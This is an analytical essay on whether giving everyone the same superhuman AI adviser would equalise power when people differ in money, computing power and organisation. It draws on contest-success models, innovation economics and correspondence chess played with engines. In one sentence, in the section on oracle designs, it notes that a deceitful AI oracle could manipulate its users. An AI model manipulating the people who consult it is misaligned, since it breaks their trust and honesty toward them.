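# Whether equal access to superhuman advice gives equal power when resources to act differ

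## The question and the terms it needs

Several heads of AI companies have proposed that everyone should be able to use superhuman artificial intelligence, partly to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. It is an open question whether that would work, because people who get the same advice differ widely in what they can do with it. Economists have long studied the related question of why a good idea alone seldom makes its owner rich, and political theorists have long argued over what power is.

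Suppose a tenant has begun to withhold part of the rent because a leak has gone unrepaired for months. The tenant and the property company that owns the building ask the same AI adviser how the dispute is likely to go and what to do, and both get a better answer than any housing lawyer could give. The tenant learns which defence fits, which photographs and letters would prove it, and when the deadline falls. To use the answer, the tenant has to take unpaid time off for the hearing, find a deposit for another flat in case things go badly, and risk the company not renewing the lease. The company forwards its answer to a staff lawyer. It can afford to lose this case, and within a week it can apply what it learned to the leases of its other 400 flats.

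The tenant has still gained something, and may have gained more than the company, which could already pay for good lawyers before the adviser existed. The two now have equal knowledge of the law, but they differ in money, staff and time as much as before. Whether the tenant ends up in a stronger position depends on how much of the company's old advantage came from knowledge.

### The case for universal access

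The proposal for equal access starts from a worry about who owns the most capable AI systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power" in the industry, which had come about "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI aims to put general AI in as many hands as possible. Six weeks later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) made it a company goal to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

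Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has set out the fullest version. His July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, promised everyone a superintelligence to direct "towards what they value in their own lives". Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, gave the reasoning. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would decide more fairly than they do now, when the two sides often differ in skills and resources. He makes the same argument about computer security and business. A lone attacker with a superhuman system could break into almost anything, but universal access would let everyone harden their defences. Similarly, a single firm with superintelligence would beat all the others. He concludes that people with powerful tools will check one another,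 as well as companies and governments.

In the lawyer example, giving everyone access to the superintelligent lawyer looks plainly better than letting one person monopolise it, and few critics would dispute that. The claim that universal access would be better than the present situation needs more support. If the tenant and the company had equally good lawyers, the company would lose its advantage in legal skill. Its greater resources would still give it an advantage, unless it had been using them mostly to buy that skill.

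Zuckerberg gives a reason for doubt in the same essay. He reassures readers who fear criminals with AI that police and armies will have more computing power and will therefore draw "significantly more intelligence from the same models". If so, a property company with more computing power than its tenant would presumably have the same advantage. Meta also plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power.

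Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026) that superintelligence for all will not empower people while a few companies control the computing power on which every personal agent depends. She wants duties of equal treatment for cloud providers, a public supply of computing power, and disclosure of who gets how much. Her objection concerns the supplier more than the users, because even if everyone got identical advice, whoever provided it would still have power over everyone who relied on it.

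Amodei, who heads a competing laboratory, raises a different doubt in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that a population or a country could resist AI surveillance, AI propaganda and swarms of armed drones only with a counterforce "comparably smart and numerous". He is thinking mainly of rival states, and he assumes that ordinary citizens would have no powerful AI of their own. Universal access would change that assumption, but it would supply only the "smart" half of his condition, because access to a brilliant adviser does not give people drones. Amodei also fears that citizens will lose influence over government once the economy no longer needs their work, and good advice would not obviously restore that leverage.

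Not all proponents claim that access is enough. Altman says that society must also make the key decisions about AI through democratic processes. In a February 2025 blog post, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on, he floated a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, which would share out a resource as well as advice.

### Advice, action and the resources to act

Superhuman advice means answers and plans better than any human expert could give, from a system that only advises. AI safety researchers call such a system an oracle. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes an oracle as a system that only answers questions and can influence the world only through its user. A more recent design, the "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would only form hypotheses about the world and use them to compute the probabilities of possible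 answers to a question. Safety researchers like such designs because they leave action to people. But this creates a problem for the distribution of power, because people differ in their ability to act.

The border between advice and action is not always clear. Even an oracle with no connection to the outside world affects that world through its answers, as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out, and a deceitful one could manipulate its users. The question of equal power assumes an honest adviser, which excludes that danger. An answer can also be a computer program that does the work once the user runs it. A workable test is whether anything happens if the user reads the answer and then does nothing. A system that drafts a letter to the landlord has only given advice, because nothing happens until the user sends it, but a system that sends the letter has acted.

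AI agents carry out tasks for people as well as answering questions. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how unequal access to agents could shift power, identifies the ability to use outside tools and databases as what lets a system act in the world "and not just advise". Much of what the companies promise involves acting. Meta, for example, describes a personal agent that works around the clock. Supposing an adviser that only advises is therefore a simplification, but it is useful because it separates what people gain from knowing what to do from what they gain from having something do it for them.

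Equal access means that everyone may put questions to the same adviser on the same terms, not that everyone makes equal use of the answers. Sharp and colleagues also distinguish formal access from effective use, and add that benefits can differ under equal access because people differ in the skills and knowledge needed to turn an AI system's output into value. Access today is unequal because cost, language and tiers of paid service divide users, according to *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025), which calls universal access a largely unexamined assumption. Making that assumption anyway gives the proposal its best chance, because poor access could not explain any inequality of power that remained.

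What turns advice into results falls under five headings:

- Capital pays for whatever the plan requires, and lets its owner wait for results or survive a failure.
- Computing power runs AI systems, and more of it lets the same model reason for longer or make more attempts.
- AI agents carry out the steps, so that a plan does not have to wait for one person's free hours.
- Organizations bring staff, routines, contacts and legal standing, through which many people can act on one plan.
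- The means of force, from bailiffs to armies, let their holders compel others and resist compulsion.

Economists would call most of these complementary assets, things needed alongside an idea to profit from it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), for example, suggests that AI could open scientific expertise to almost anyone, while large-scale computing, proprietary databases, automated laboratories, technical staff and the capital to combine them remain "distributed very unequally". A researcher could then know which experiment to run but have no laboratory to run it in.

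### Better off, more capable, more powerful

Some theorists define power as the ability to do something, others as the ability to make other people do what one wants. The sociologist Max Weber, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* quotes for the second view, defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will "despite resistance". *The Grammar of Social Power* offers a way to combine the two views, defining social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some people and despite the resistance of others. In this report, power likewise means the ability to bring about what one wants, including against opposition. It is relative because opponents have abilities too, so everyone's abilities can grow without changing the balance between them.

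This definition separates three claims that defenders of universal access often conflate: that everyone becomes better off, that everyone becomes able to do more, and that power becomes more equal. Meta makes all three within a few pages of its essay, writing that past inventions left "more people sharing greater prosperity, health, and freedom", that each person will become "more capable of shaping the future", and that the result will be a balance of power that favours individuals. Altman was more careful in the February 2025 post, writing that most measures of welfare improve with technology on average and over the long term, "but increasing equality does not seem technologically determined".

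Equal access to the adviser can leave the tenant of the leaking flat able to do more, but no more likely to win the dispute with the company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tenant puts 2 units of effort into the dispute, counting time, money and skill together, and the company puts in 8. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, the tenant wins one time in five. If both then get the adviser and it doubles what their effort achieves, the tenant's effort counts as 4 and the company's as 16, so the tenant still wins one time in five. Meanwhile, the adviser has found the tenant an unclaimed tax refund and a cheaper electricity tariff, and explained how to appeal against a parking fine. The tenant is richer and can do things they could not do a year ago.

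A dispute like this is a contest, meaning that one side's gain depends on how its effort compares with its rival's. The tax refund is not a contest, at least not with the landlord, so the tenant keeps the whole benefit. Much of the disagreement about universal access may arise because people are thinking of different parts of life.

If the company already had excellent lawyers and the adviser lifted it only from 8 to 10 while the tenant went from 2 to 4, the tenant's chance would rise to 29% and the gap would narrow. If the company could instead use its staff and software to act on the advice and reach 24, the tenant's chance would fall to 14% and the gap would widen, although the tenant would be twice as effective as before. The gap here means the ratio of the two sides' effectiveness, because only the ratio matters in this contest. When both sides doubled, the ratio stayed at four to one,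 although the difference grew from 6 units to 12.

The effect of equal advice also depends on who had the knowledge beforehand. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), an economic model of access to scarce goods, shows that equalising land ownership can increase inequality of access if the people with much land had little purchasing power, because their land had made up for their lack of money. Knowledge might work the same way. A tenants' organiser with thirty years of experience in housing law and no money has one advantage over the company, and an adviser that gives everyone the same knowledge removes it. If the company had both the knowledge and the money, which is surely more common, the same adviser removes one of its two advantages.

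### What the evidence can and cannot show

No one has yet had superhuman advice on everything, though AI has overtaken the best human experts in some areas, such as chess. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote in 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", not that it has arrived, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Evidence about equal access to superhuman advice therefore has to come by analogy, from narrow superhuman systems, from AI advisers weaker than the one in the question, and from older kinds of information that many people came to share.

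Chess programs are the best example of a narrow system. They play far better than any person, and anyone with a phone can consult one, so their advice is superhuman and available widely enough for this question. Chess is useful for studying how free superhuman advice affects a ranking of people, but it reveals little about the effects of money, organizations or force, because the rules give both players the same pieces and exclude most of the outside world.

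Researchers can compare people who have weaker AI advisers with people who do not, on work that matters to them. These tools have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers in some settings and widened it in others. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, discuss an example of each. In a call centre, an AI tool raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among novices and the less skilled, but did very little for the most experienced. In a university debating competition, generative AI made the stronger debaters 12% more likely to win and hardly changed the results of the weaker ones. The three economists explain the difference by what the tool replaced. In the call centre, it supplied predictions that experienced workers could already make for themselves. In the debates, it helped those with the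 judgment to pick out its better suggestions. It may matter as much that debaters can win only if their opponents lose, whereas call-centre workers can solve more problems without taking anything from their colleagues.

Both studies, however, compare people who differ in skill, whereas the tenant lacks resources. Sharp and colleagues add that the levelling results come from people working with a tool, and they doubt the results would hold for agents that run whole tasks with little human input. Trials also usually give advice to some people and withhold it from others, so part of the effect they measure may be the advantage of knowing what a competitor does not. That part would disappear under equal access.

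Older kinds of shared information, such as land registers, satellite maps, market news by mobile phone and published military knowledge, make up for some of this. They reached whole populations, with land, income and sometimes lives at stake, and researchers can follow the effects for years, including how richer or stronger rivals responded. But the information itself is limited. A land register, for example, records who owns a field but does not show a poor farmer how to defend the claim, whom to approach for a loan or which neighbours would join a lawsuit. A superhuman adviser might give this advice, which could itself bring in some of the missing resources. The older cases may therefore understate how much advice could help people with few resources, and also how much it could help people with many, who would ask the same adviser how to keep what they have.

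## How equal advice combines with unequal resources

### Who profits from an idea that everyone has

If everyone can ask the same adviser, nobody can keep its good ideas private. Firms face a similar problem in markets where rivals can quickly copy a new product. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, David Teece asked why inventors in such markets often earn less from their inventions than competitors or suppliers do.

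One of his main examples is the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into a picture of a slice through the body. It was based on research by Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at EMI, a British company that also made records, films and electronics. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and reliable servicing. EMI had no organization to provide either and was slow to see how much they mattered. General Electric (GE) and Technicare already had such organizations and a reputation among hospitals, and they could take EMI's scanner apart and copy its main features. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had passed EMI, and GE soon passed Technicare. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner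 business drove EMI into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries. EMI's troubles also had other causes, including a US government requirement, introduced in 1977, for approval of expensive equipment. This cut the market sharply, but it did so for GE and Technicare as well.

Teece explains such cases by first considering how easily others can copy the idea, which depends on the technology and the law. Coca-Cola has kept its syrup formula secret, whereas anyone can use the simplex algorithm, a published mathematical procedure for planning problems. Patents help less than people expect, because competitors can often design around them. If copying is hard, the inventor has time to build a factory or find a partner, and usually profits. If copying is easy, competitors enter and at first compete over the design. Once one design wins, price matters more, and firms have to produce and sell in volume.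 By then every serious competitor has the idea, so the money goes to those with the factories, distributors and repair staff. In the extreme case, established firms with a complete monopoly of an asset that everyone needed could take all the profit from an idea they did not invent.

The owner of an asset can demand more when there are few alternatives. Teece calls an asset generic if nobody has to adapt it to the new product. Ordinary machinery can make a new running shoe, apart from the moulds for the soles, so the designer can choose among many factories. An asset is specialised if it depends on the product or the product depends on it, but not both. Container shipping depended heavily on trucks, for example, but truck owners could cheaply switch from containers back to flatbeds. An asset is cospecialised if it and the product depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops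 equipped for it, and that equipment was of little use without Mazda's cars. Specialised and cospecialised assets are hard to rent, because whoever builds one may be stuck with it if the product fails or the partner leaves. Large established firms tend to have them already.

Teece uses IBM's personal computer, which went on sale in 1981, to show how such assets can help an ordinary idea succeed. Its design was unremarkable and most of its parts came off the shelf, yet IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Software writers and shops trusted the company's name, and by mid-1983 customers could choose from at least 3,000 hardware and software products that worked with the computer. Other manufacturers then copied the machine and took part of the market, so IBM's advantage did not last.

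With equal access to a superhuman adviser, everyone would have an idea from the start, so no inventor would have a lead over imitators. On Teece's reasoning, the gains would then go to whoever held the scarce assets, and the largest firms do not always hold them. In the 1960s Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam, but many small firms copied it and won because their costs were lower. If the adviser recommends something that requires only what most people have, people with few resources might do as well as the rich.

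However, the argument fits firms better than people. Teece assumes that generic assets are always available in an industry, which is roughly true for a company that can borrow. Money is the most generic asset, but a lack of it holds back a tenant in a dispute with a landlord. He also measures profits rather than overall benefits. Hospitals were probably better off buying scanners from companies that could repair them, so an idea can do a great deal of good even if its inventor earns little.

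### What happened to the AI companies

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's argument to the companies that build AI models. They expected the knowledge of how to build a model to spread, because engineers change jobs, models leak and patents protect little in this field. They still predicted that a few firms would dominate, because the leading firms controlled computing power, the systems that deliver a model to users, safety procedures, the tests that rank models, private training data and the feedback that users generate. Meta alone planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. The economists thought that newcomers would mostly end up building applications on other companies' models.

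Azoulay and colleagues already had some evidence from the leak of Meta's Llama model. Its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, appeared online in March 2023, a week after the company began taking requests for access. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers released many variants within a month, and by the end of 2023, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups descended from Llama. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still kept attracting users, and Azoulay and colleagues doubted that open models would break the leaders' hold. But in the comparisons they cite, the best closed models still outperformed the open ones, so users had a simpler reason not to switch.

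Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from such companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

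The owners of the chips have not taken all the gains, though. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and kept about 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, marketing and partners' fees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of its computing bill went on research, training and internal use, which was the main source of its operating loss. In the filing, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Sales through the three brought in 48% of its revenue, and it has promised to spend at least $269 billion with them whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). This looks like a milder version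 of what Teece described, because the asset owners earn money from Anthropic in several ways but also compete with each other for its business, which limits what each can demand.

Azoulay and colleagues saw the best hope for open competition in a single "rogue" technology giant, perhaps Meta, that would keep giving its models away. In April 2026 Meta instead released a closed model, Muse Spark (Bloomberg, *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group*, 2026). In October, a few days after launching a closed model that it considered a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, it published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open. By then Chinese developers had become the dominant suppliers of open models, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said that the company generally does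 not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Anyone may download Muse Spark Open, but to run it on a desk Meta suggests using two Mac Studio computers with Apple's M5 Ultra chips.

### What the same advice is worth to different people

All this concerns firms that sell to a market. For a single person with a decision to make, economists define the value of information as the difference between how well the person can expect to do with it and without it:

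V = E[max over a in A of E(u(a,θ) | s)] − max over a in A of E(u(a,θ))

Here θ (theta) stands for the facts the person does not know, such as whether a court would accept a certain defence. A is the set of actions open to the person, a is one of them, and u(a,θ) is how good the result is for the person if they choose a and the facts are θ. The advice is s. E is the average over everything that might be true, weighted by how likely it is, and E(… | s) is the same average after hearing the advice. "Max" means that the person takes the best action available. In the first half of the formula, the person hears the advice and then chooses, and the outer E averages over what the adviser might say. In the second half, the person chooses without advice. V is the gain from hearing the advice before choosing.

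For one person deciding alone, V is never negative, because the person can ignore the advice. If A contains only one action, V is zero, because the person will take that action whatever the advice is. A tenant who cannot miss a day's work, has no savings and would have nowhere to go after an eviction may have only one real option, which is to pay. Even the best legal advice is then worth nothing to that tenant, unless it reveals an option the tenant had overlooked.

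In an invented example, two people can invest in the same two projects, but one person has 100 and the other has 10. One project triples whatever goes into it and the other loses everything, and neither person can tell which is which. Without advice, each can split their money evenly between the projects and be sure of one and a half times the stake, so they end up with 150 and 15. If a good adviser tells both of them which project to choose, they end up with 300 and 30. The advice is worth 150 to the richer person and 15 to the poorer one, and the ratio between their wealth is still 10 to 1. If a doubling of wealth matters as much to a poor person as to a rich one, the advice has raised their welfare equally, since it doubled what each would otherwise have had. The gap in money has still grown from 90 to 270, and it would keep growing if they repeated this every year at the same rate of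 return.

Now suppose that neither project accepts less than 100. The person with 10 can only keep the 10, so the advice is worth nothing to them. The person with 100 puts it all into the right project and has 300, and the ratio rises to 30 to 1. Part of that rise comes from the minimum stake alone. Without advice, the richer person could have guessed and ended up with 150 on average, 15 times what the poorer person has. Giving both people the same free advice doubled this ratio.

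Nobody in the example lost money, but if the two later bid for the same house, the poorer one would be competing with someone who has 300 instead of 100. A minimum can also separate people who were nearly equal. Someone with 90 would still have 90, while a neighbour with 100 would have 300. Such minimums are common, for example in deposits on flats, lawyers' advance fees and the smallest plot of land a seller will split off.

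Even without a threshold, advice is worth more to someone who can use it on a larger scale. In *Informational Economies of Scale*, Robert Wilson (1975) analysed firms that pay for technological information. He assumed that physical production had no advantages of scale, so doubling a factory's size doubled both its output and its cost. Large firms could still be more profitable than small ones, because a firm pays for a piece of information once and can use it on everything it produces. Better information makes it worthwhile to expand, which in turn makes it worthwhile to pay for even better information. Wilson found that when firms freely choose both their scale and their information, the best size has no upper limit.

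Equal access breaks part of this loop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a consultant charges 500 for advice that saves a landlord 5 per flat. A company with 400 flats saves 2,000, so it hires the consultant and comes out 1,500 ahead, or 3.75 per flat. An owner with 10 flats would save only 50, so they don't hire the consultant. If an adviser then gives both the same advice free, each keeps the full 5 per flat. The company gains 500 from the change and the small owner only 50, but the small owner is no longer at a disadvantage per flat. When better-resourced people were already paying for good advice, free advice can narrow the relative gap even though they still gain more in total. If nobody could buy the advice before, because it was better than any human expert's, the company gains the whole 2,000 and the small owner 50, in proportion to their size.

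### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The investors and landlords in these examples do not compete with each other. For contests such as lawsuits, economists often use a formula that goes back to Gordon Tullock:

share = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here x is one side's effort, y is the other's, and r sets how strongly the result depends on the ratio between them. Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, explains that the share can mean either the chance of winning the prize or the part of it that each side gets. He applies this to battles, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings. If r is 1, each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, so a tenant who puts in 2 units against a company's 8 wins one time in five.

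If two sides have resources of 90 and 10, and r is 1, they get shares of 90% and 10%. If advice triples the effectiveness of both, the contest is 270 against 30, and the shares are still 90% and 10%. Any multiplier applied to both sides leaves their shares unchanged, whatever the value of r. This is a defining property of the formula in both *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) and *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025).

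If the advice instead adds 50 to each side, the contest is 140 against 60, and the shares become 70 to 30. This happens when advice does work that each side previously needed resources for. The weaker side benefits more because 50 is a much larger addition to 10 than to 90. Yu calls such an addition a headstart, and it has less effect as the other resources grow. In one of Yu's examples, three contestants each have a headstart of 1 and put in efforts of 2, 1 and 0. The strongest has a one-in-two chance of winning, which rises to five in nine if all efforts double. Similarly, if advice added 50 to each side of the 90–10 contest and also tripled what each side's own resources could do, the contest would be 320 against 80, and the shares would be 80 to 20. The weaker side would still gain, but only half as much as from the headstart alone. Yu also points out that headstarts can replace effort.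 A well-advised tenant might spend fewer evenings on the case and take the benefit as free time instead of a better chance of winning.

The third possibility is that advice changes r. If r rises from 1 to 2, the resources of 90 and 10 count as 8,100 and 100, and the shares are about 99 to 1. Advice might raise r by removing the mistakes and surprises that sometimes let the weaker side win. If neither side's lawyers ever missed a deadline or overlooked a document, the result of a lawsuit would depend more on who could pay for experts and appeals. Advice could also lower r, and if r fell to one half, the shares would be 75 to 25. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding". Some models of combat are an extreme case in which the larger force always wins.

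These results depend on the assumption that ratios decide contests, and Hirshleifer's own paper gives reasons to doubt it. Under the ratio formula, a side that puts in nothing loses everything, however little the other side spends. In reality a tenant who does not fight usually keeps something, if only because it costs the landlord effort to collect. Hirshleifer therefore proposes an alternative in which the difference between the two sides decides:

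share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and k sets how much each unit of difference counts. With k at 0.02, resources of 90 and 10 give shares of about 83 to 17. The same three kinds of advice now have quite different effects:

| What the advice does | Shares if the ratio decides | Shares if the difference decides |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 90 to 10 | 83 to 17 |
| Adds 50 to each side | 70 to 30 | 83 to 17 |
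| Triples the effectiveness of both | 90 to 10 | 99 to 1 |
| Makes an advantage more decisive (r from 1 to 2, or k from 0.02 to 0.04) | 99 to 1 | 96 to 4 |

If the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' resources, advice that multiplies resources helps the stronger side. When both sides' resources triple, a lead of 80 becomes a lead of 240. Advice that adds 50 to each side leaves the lead at 80 and the outcome unchanged. Only advice that makes an advantage more decisive widens the gap under both the difference and ratio formulas. Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to suit battles under close to ideal conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that stay fully effective. The difference formula fits better where the weaker side has somewhere to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A superhuman adviser would improve everyone's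 information, which might push some contests towards the ratio formula, but it would not remove hiding places or fatigue.

Both formulas use what each side commits to the contest, which can be much less than it owns. A company that could spend 90 on a dispute with one tenant may spend only 30, because it has other uses for the money. If the tenant puts in all 10, they get a quarter of the prize instead of the tenth they would get if the company spent all 90. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer contenders often improve their position against richer ones because they have more reason to fight hard, and he explains political redistribution from rich to poor partly in this way. He also finds that the richer side gains when conflict is decisive enough. In the example, raising r from 1 to 2 would reduce the tenant's share from a quarter to a tenth, even though the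 company would still be spending only a third of what it could.

### Replace, multiply or make decisive

The effect of giving the same advice to people with unequal resources depends on whether the advice replaces the scarce resource, multiplies it or makes an advantage in it more decisive. If the advice replaces the resource, the gap should narrow, because the people who lacked the resource gain most. This fits the call-centre tool that helped novices and did little for experienced workers, where the scarce resource was skill. If the advice multiplies the resource, everyone gains in proportion to what they had, and the ratio between them stays the same unless a threshold shuts some people out. The balance of power then also stays the same if ratios decide the contest, but not if differences do. If the advice makes an advantage more decisive, the gap widens, and the weaker side can end up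 worse off than before anyone had the advice.

The same advice can replace one resource and multiply another. The adviser replaces the lawyer the tenant could not afford. For the company, it multiplies what the staff can do, because they can use one answer in hundreds of flats. So any analysis should first establish which resource was holding the weaker side back. If tenants lose because they do not know the law, the adviser gives them what they lacked. But knowing the law does not solve the problem if they lose because they cannot risk their home, while the company can leave a flat empty for months waiting for a better deal.

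## Chess: superhuman advice that anyone can have

Chess makes it easy to see when advice makes up for a missing resource and when it makes an advantage more decisive. The main resource is the pieces on the board, and removing some from one side shows what happens when resources differ.

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest, costs nothing, and the website Lichess lets any visitor use it. Players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

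expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so two equally rated players each expect to score 0.5 per game, and a player rated 400 points above their opponent expects 0.91. The formula for these expected scores is the difference formula for contests in another notation. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and gives about 2200 for a master, 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and 3549 for Stockfish 14. At those ratings, Carlsen would score about 2 points in 100 games against Stockfish. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing other engines.

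Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, allows them to consult engines, which is cheating in ordinary tournaments. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the correspondence world championship, and its rules require every rated event to allow computers (ICCF, 2026). The championship finals therefore come close to a case where both sides have the same superhuman adviser and the same resources.

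### When both players consult engines

Hans Berliner, an American computer scientist, won the 5th correspondence world championship in 1968 with 14 points from 16 games, three points more than anyone else, according to Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*. He had 12 more wins than losses. Players then worked mainly from books and magazines. In the 22nd final, played from 2005 to 2007, 11.5 points were enough for first place, according to the obituary *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*. Jon Edwards, a retired computing administrator from Princeton University, won the 32nd final in 2022 with 9 points, from 2 wins and 14 draws.

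The 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship final had 17 players and 136 games, of which 119 were drawn. Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. In the thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a member of the US Chess Federation's forum ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish, found that the final positions were even, and guessed at special circumstances. The other 16 players drew 116 of the 120 games they played among themselves. The results table in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) has four players tied on 9 points, and Edwards came first on a tie-break of 68.25 to 68. One of his two wins resulted from a clerical error, as he admits in a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

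The 33rd final began in November 2022 and ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins followed from the sudden death of one player, the former champion Alexander Dronov, according to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Ten opponents won against him, drew all their other games and shared the title. The other six drew every game, including the one with Dronov, and missed the title by half a point. The ICCF has since changed its rules so that an adjudicator will usually decide a player's unfinished games if the player dies.

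The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players because the ICCF could not find 17 who were both qualified and willing. By late August 2026 the players had finished 54% of the games, "unfortunately all in draws!", as Tani (2026) wrote in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

Edwards has described winning a North American event in 1996 with a score of +9, when the engines on sale were too weak to matter much. When he recently checked his old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. His opponents presumably made errors too, or he could not have won so often. Later, when everyone had engines, he could still win by doing more research than his opponents. In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, he played a bishop move that engines rated as a mistake, even after days of calculation, because it seemed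 to lose a piece. The engine found that White wins by force only after Edwards entered the following moves himself.

Such chances then became rare. Edwards blames engines that evaluate positions with neural networks, which arrived within about two years. Players also have databases of millions of games, and tables that give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. In the 32nd final he still believed that people plan better than engines in blocked positions, and he devoted thousands of hours to one such game against Sergey Osipov, which ended in a draw after 119 moves. In Carter (2022), *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, he said that the final and the preparation for it had taken "12-hour days for years". Results in the finals are now nearly equal, but they don't show how much work each player had to do to achieve them.

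### Why the results became equal

The finalists start each game with the same pieces. White has a slight advantage from moving first, but the players alternate colors. Any remaining difference between them must come from how they use the advice, and better advice leaves less room for such differences.

Hardware could still give some players an advantage, because a faster computer lets the same engine look further ahead. Edwards has two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and by the end of the Osipov game he was using one of them for that game alone. He also trains his own neural networks on the best correspondence games, according to the podcast Back in America. With all this, he scored one point more than he would have with 16 straight draws. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* explains that most players can now afford a powerful desktop computer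 and that large databases are easy to assemble or buy. The Spectator calls powerful hardware "table stakes" in this kind of chess, meaning a player needs it to take part at all. On this account, computing power works like the minimum investment in the example of the two projects. Anyone below the minimum has little chance, but being far above it helps little.

There is some evidence about what happens below the minimum. Edwards claims that international sanctions have kept powerful computers from Russian players, and that this is the main reason Russia finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad, the team championship. He may exaggerate, since three of the ten joint winners of the 33rd final were Russian, and that final began nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which led to the strictest sanctions. The Olympiad and the final don't strictly contradict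 each other, because individual Russians may have bought good machines earlier. Edwards also partly attributes his win over Lobanov to his opponent's lack of hardware, but that game dates from 2017, before those sanctions, and his own notes explain the win by the bishop move. Finalists have to qualify through several stages over many years, so the finals provide little evidence about people who lacked the computers or the time.

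The last reason for the equality is that chess has draws. Under the contest formulas, even a small advantage increases a side's share, but in chess a player who is slightly ahead usually cannot force a win against good defence, so both players get half a point. Draws may therefore hide differences between the players or their machines that are too small to decide a game.

In September 2025 the ICCF began an unrated trial for players rated over 2500, in which games start from openings that favour one side. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between engines that uses such openings to avoid endless draws, selected them (ICCF, 2025). Harvey Williamson, who is taking part, expected 99% of the games to have a winner, as he wrote in the discussion that followed Uski's (2025) *ICCF tries to value draws*. The federation can keep such an event fair by having each pair of players meet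 twice, once on each side of the position, but a landlord and tenant in a dispute cannot swap sides.

### Taking pieces off the board

Strong players have long given weaker ones a handicap, or "odds", by starting without one of their pieces. Odds games between an engine and a person show how far better judgement can make up for fewer resources.

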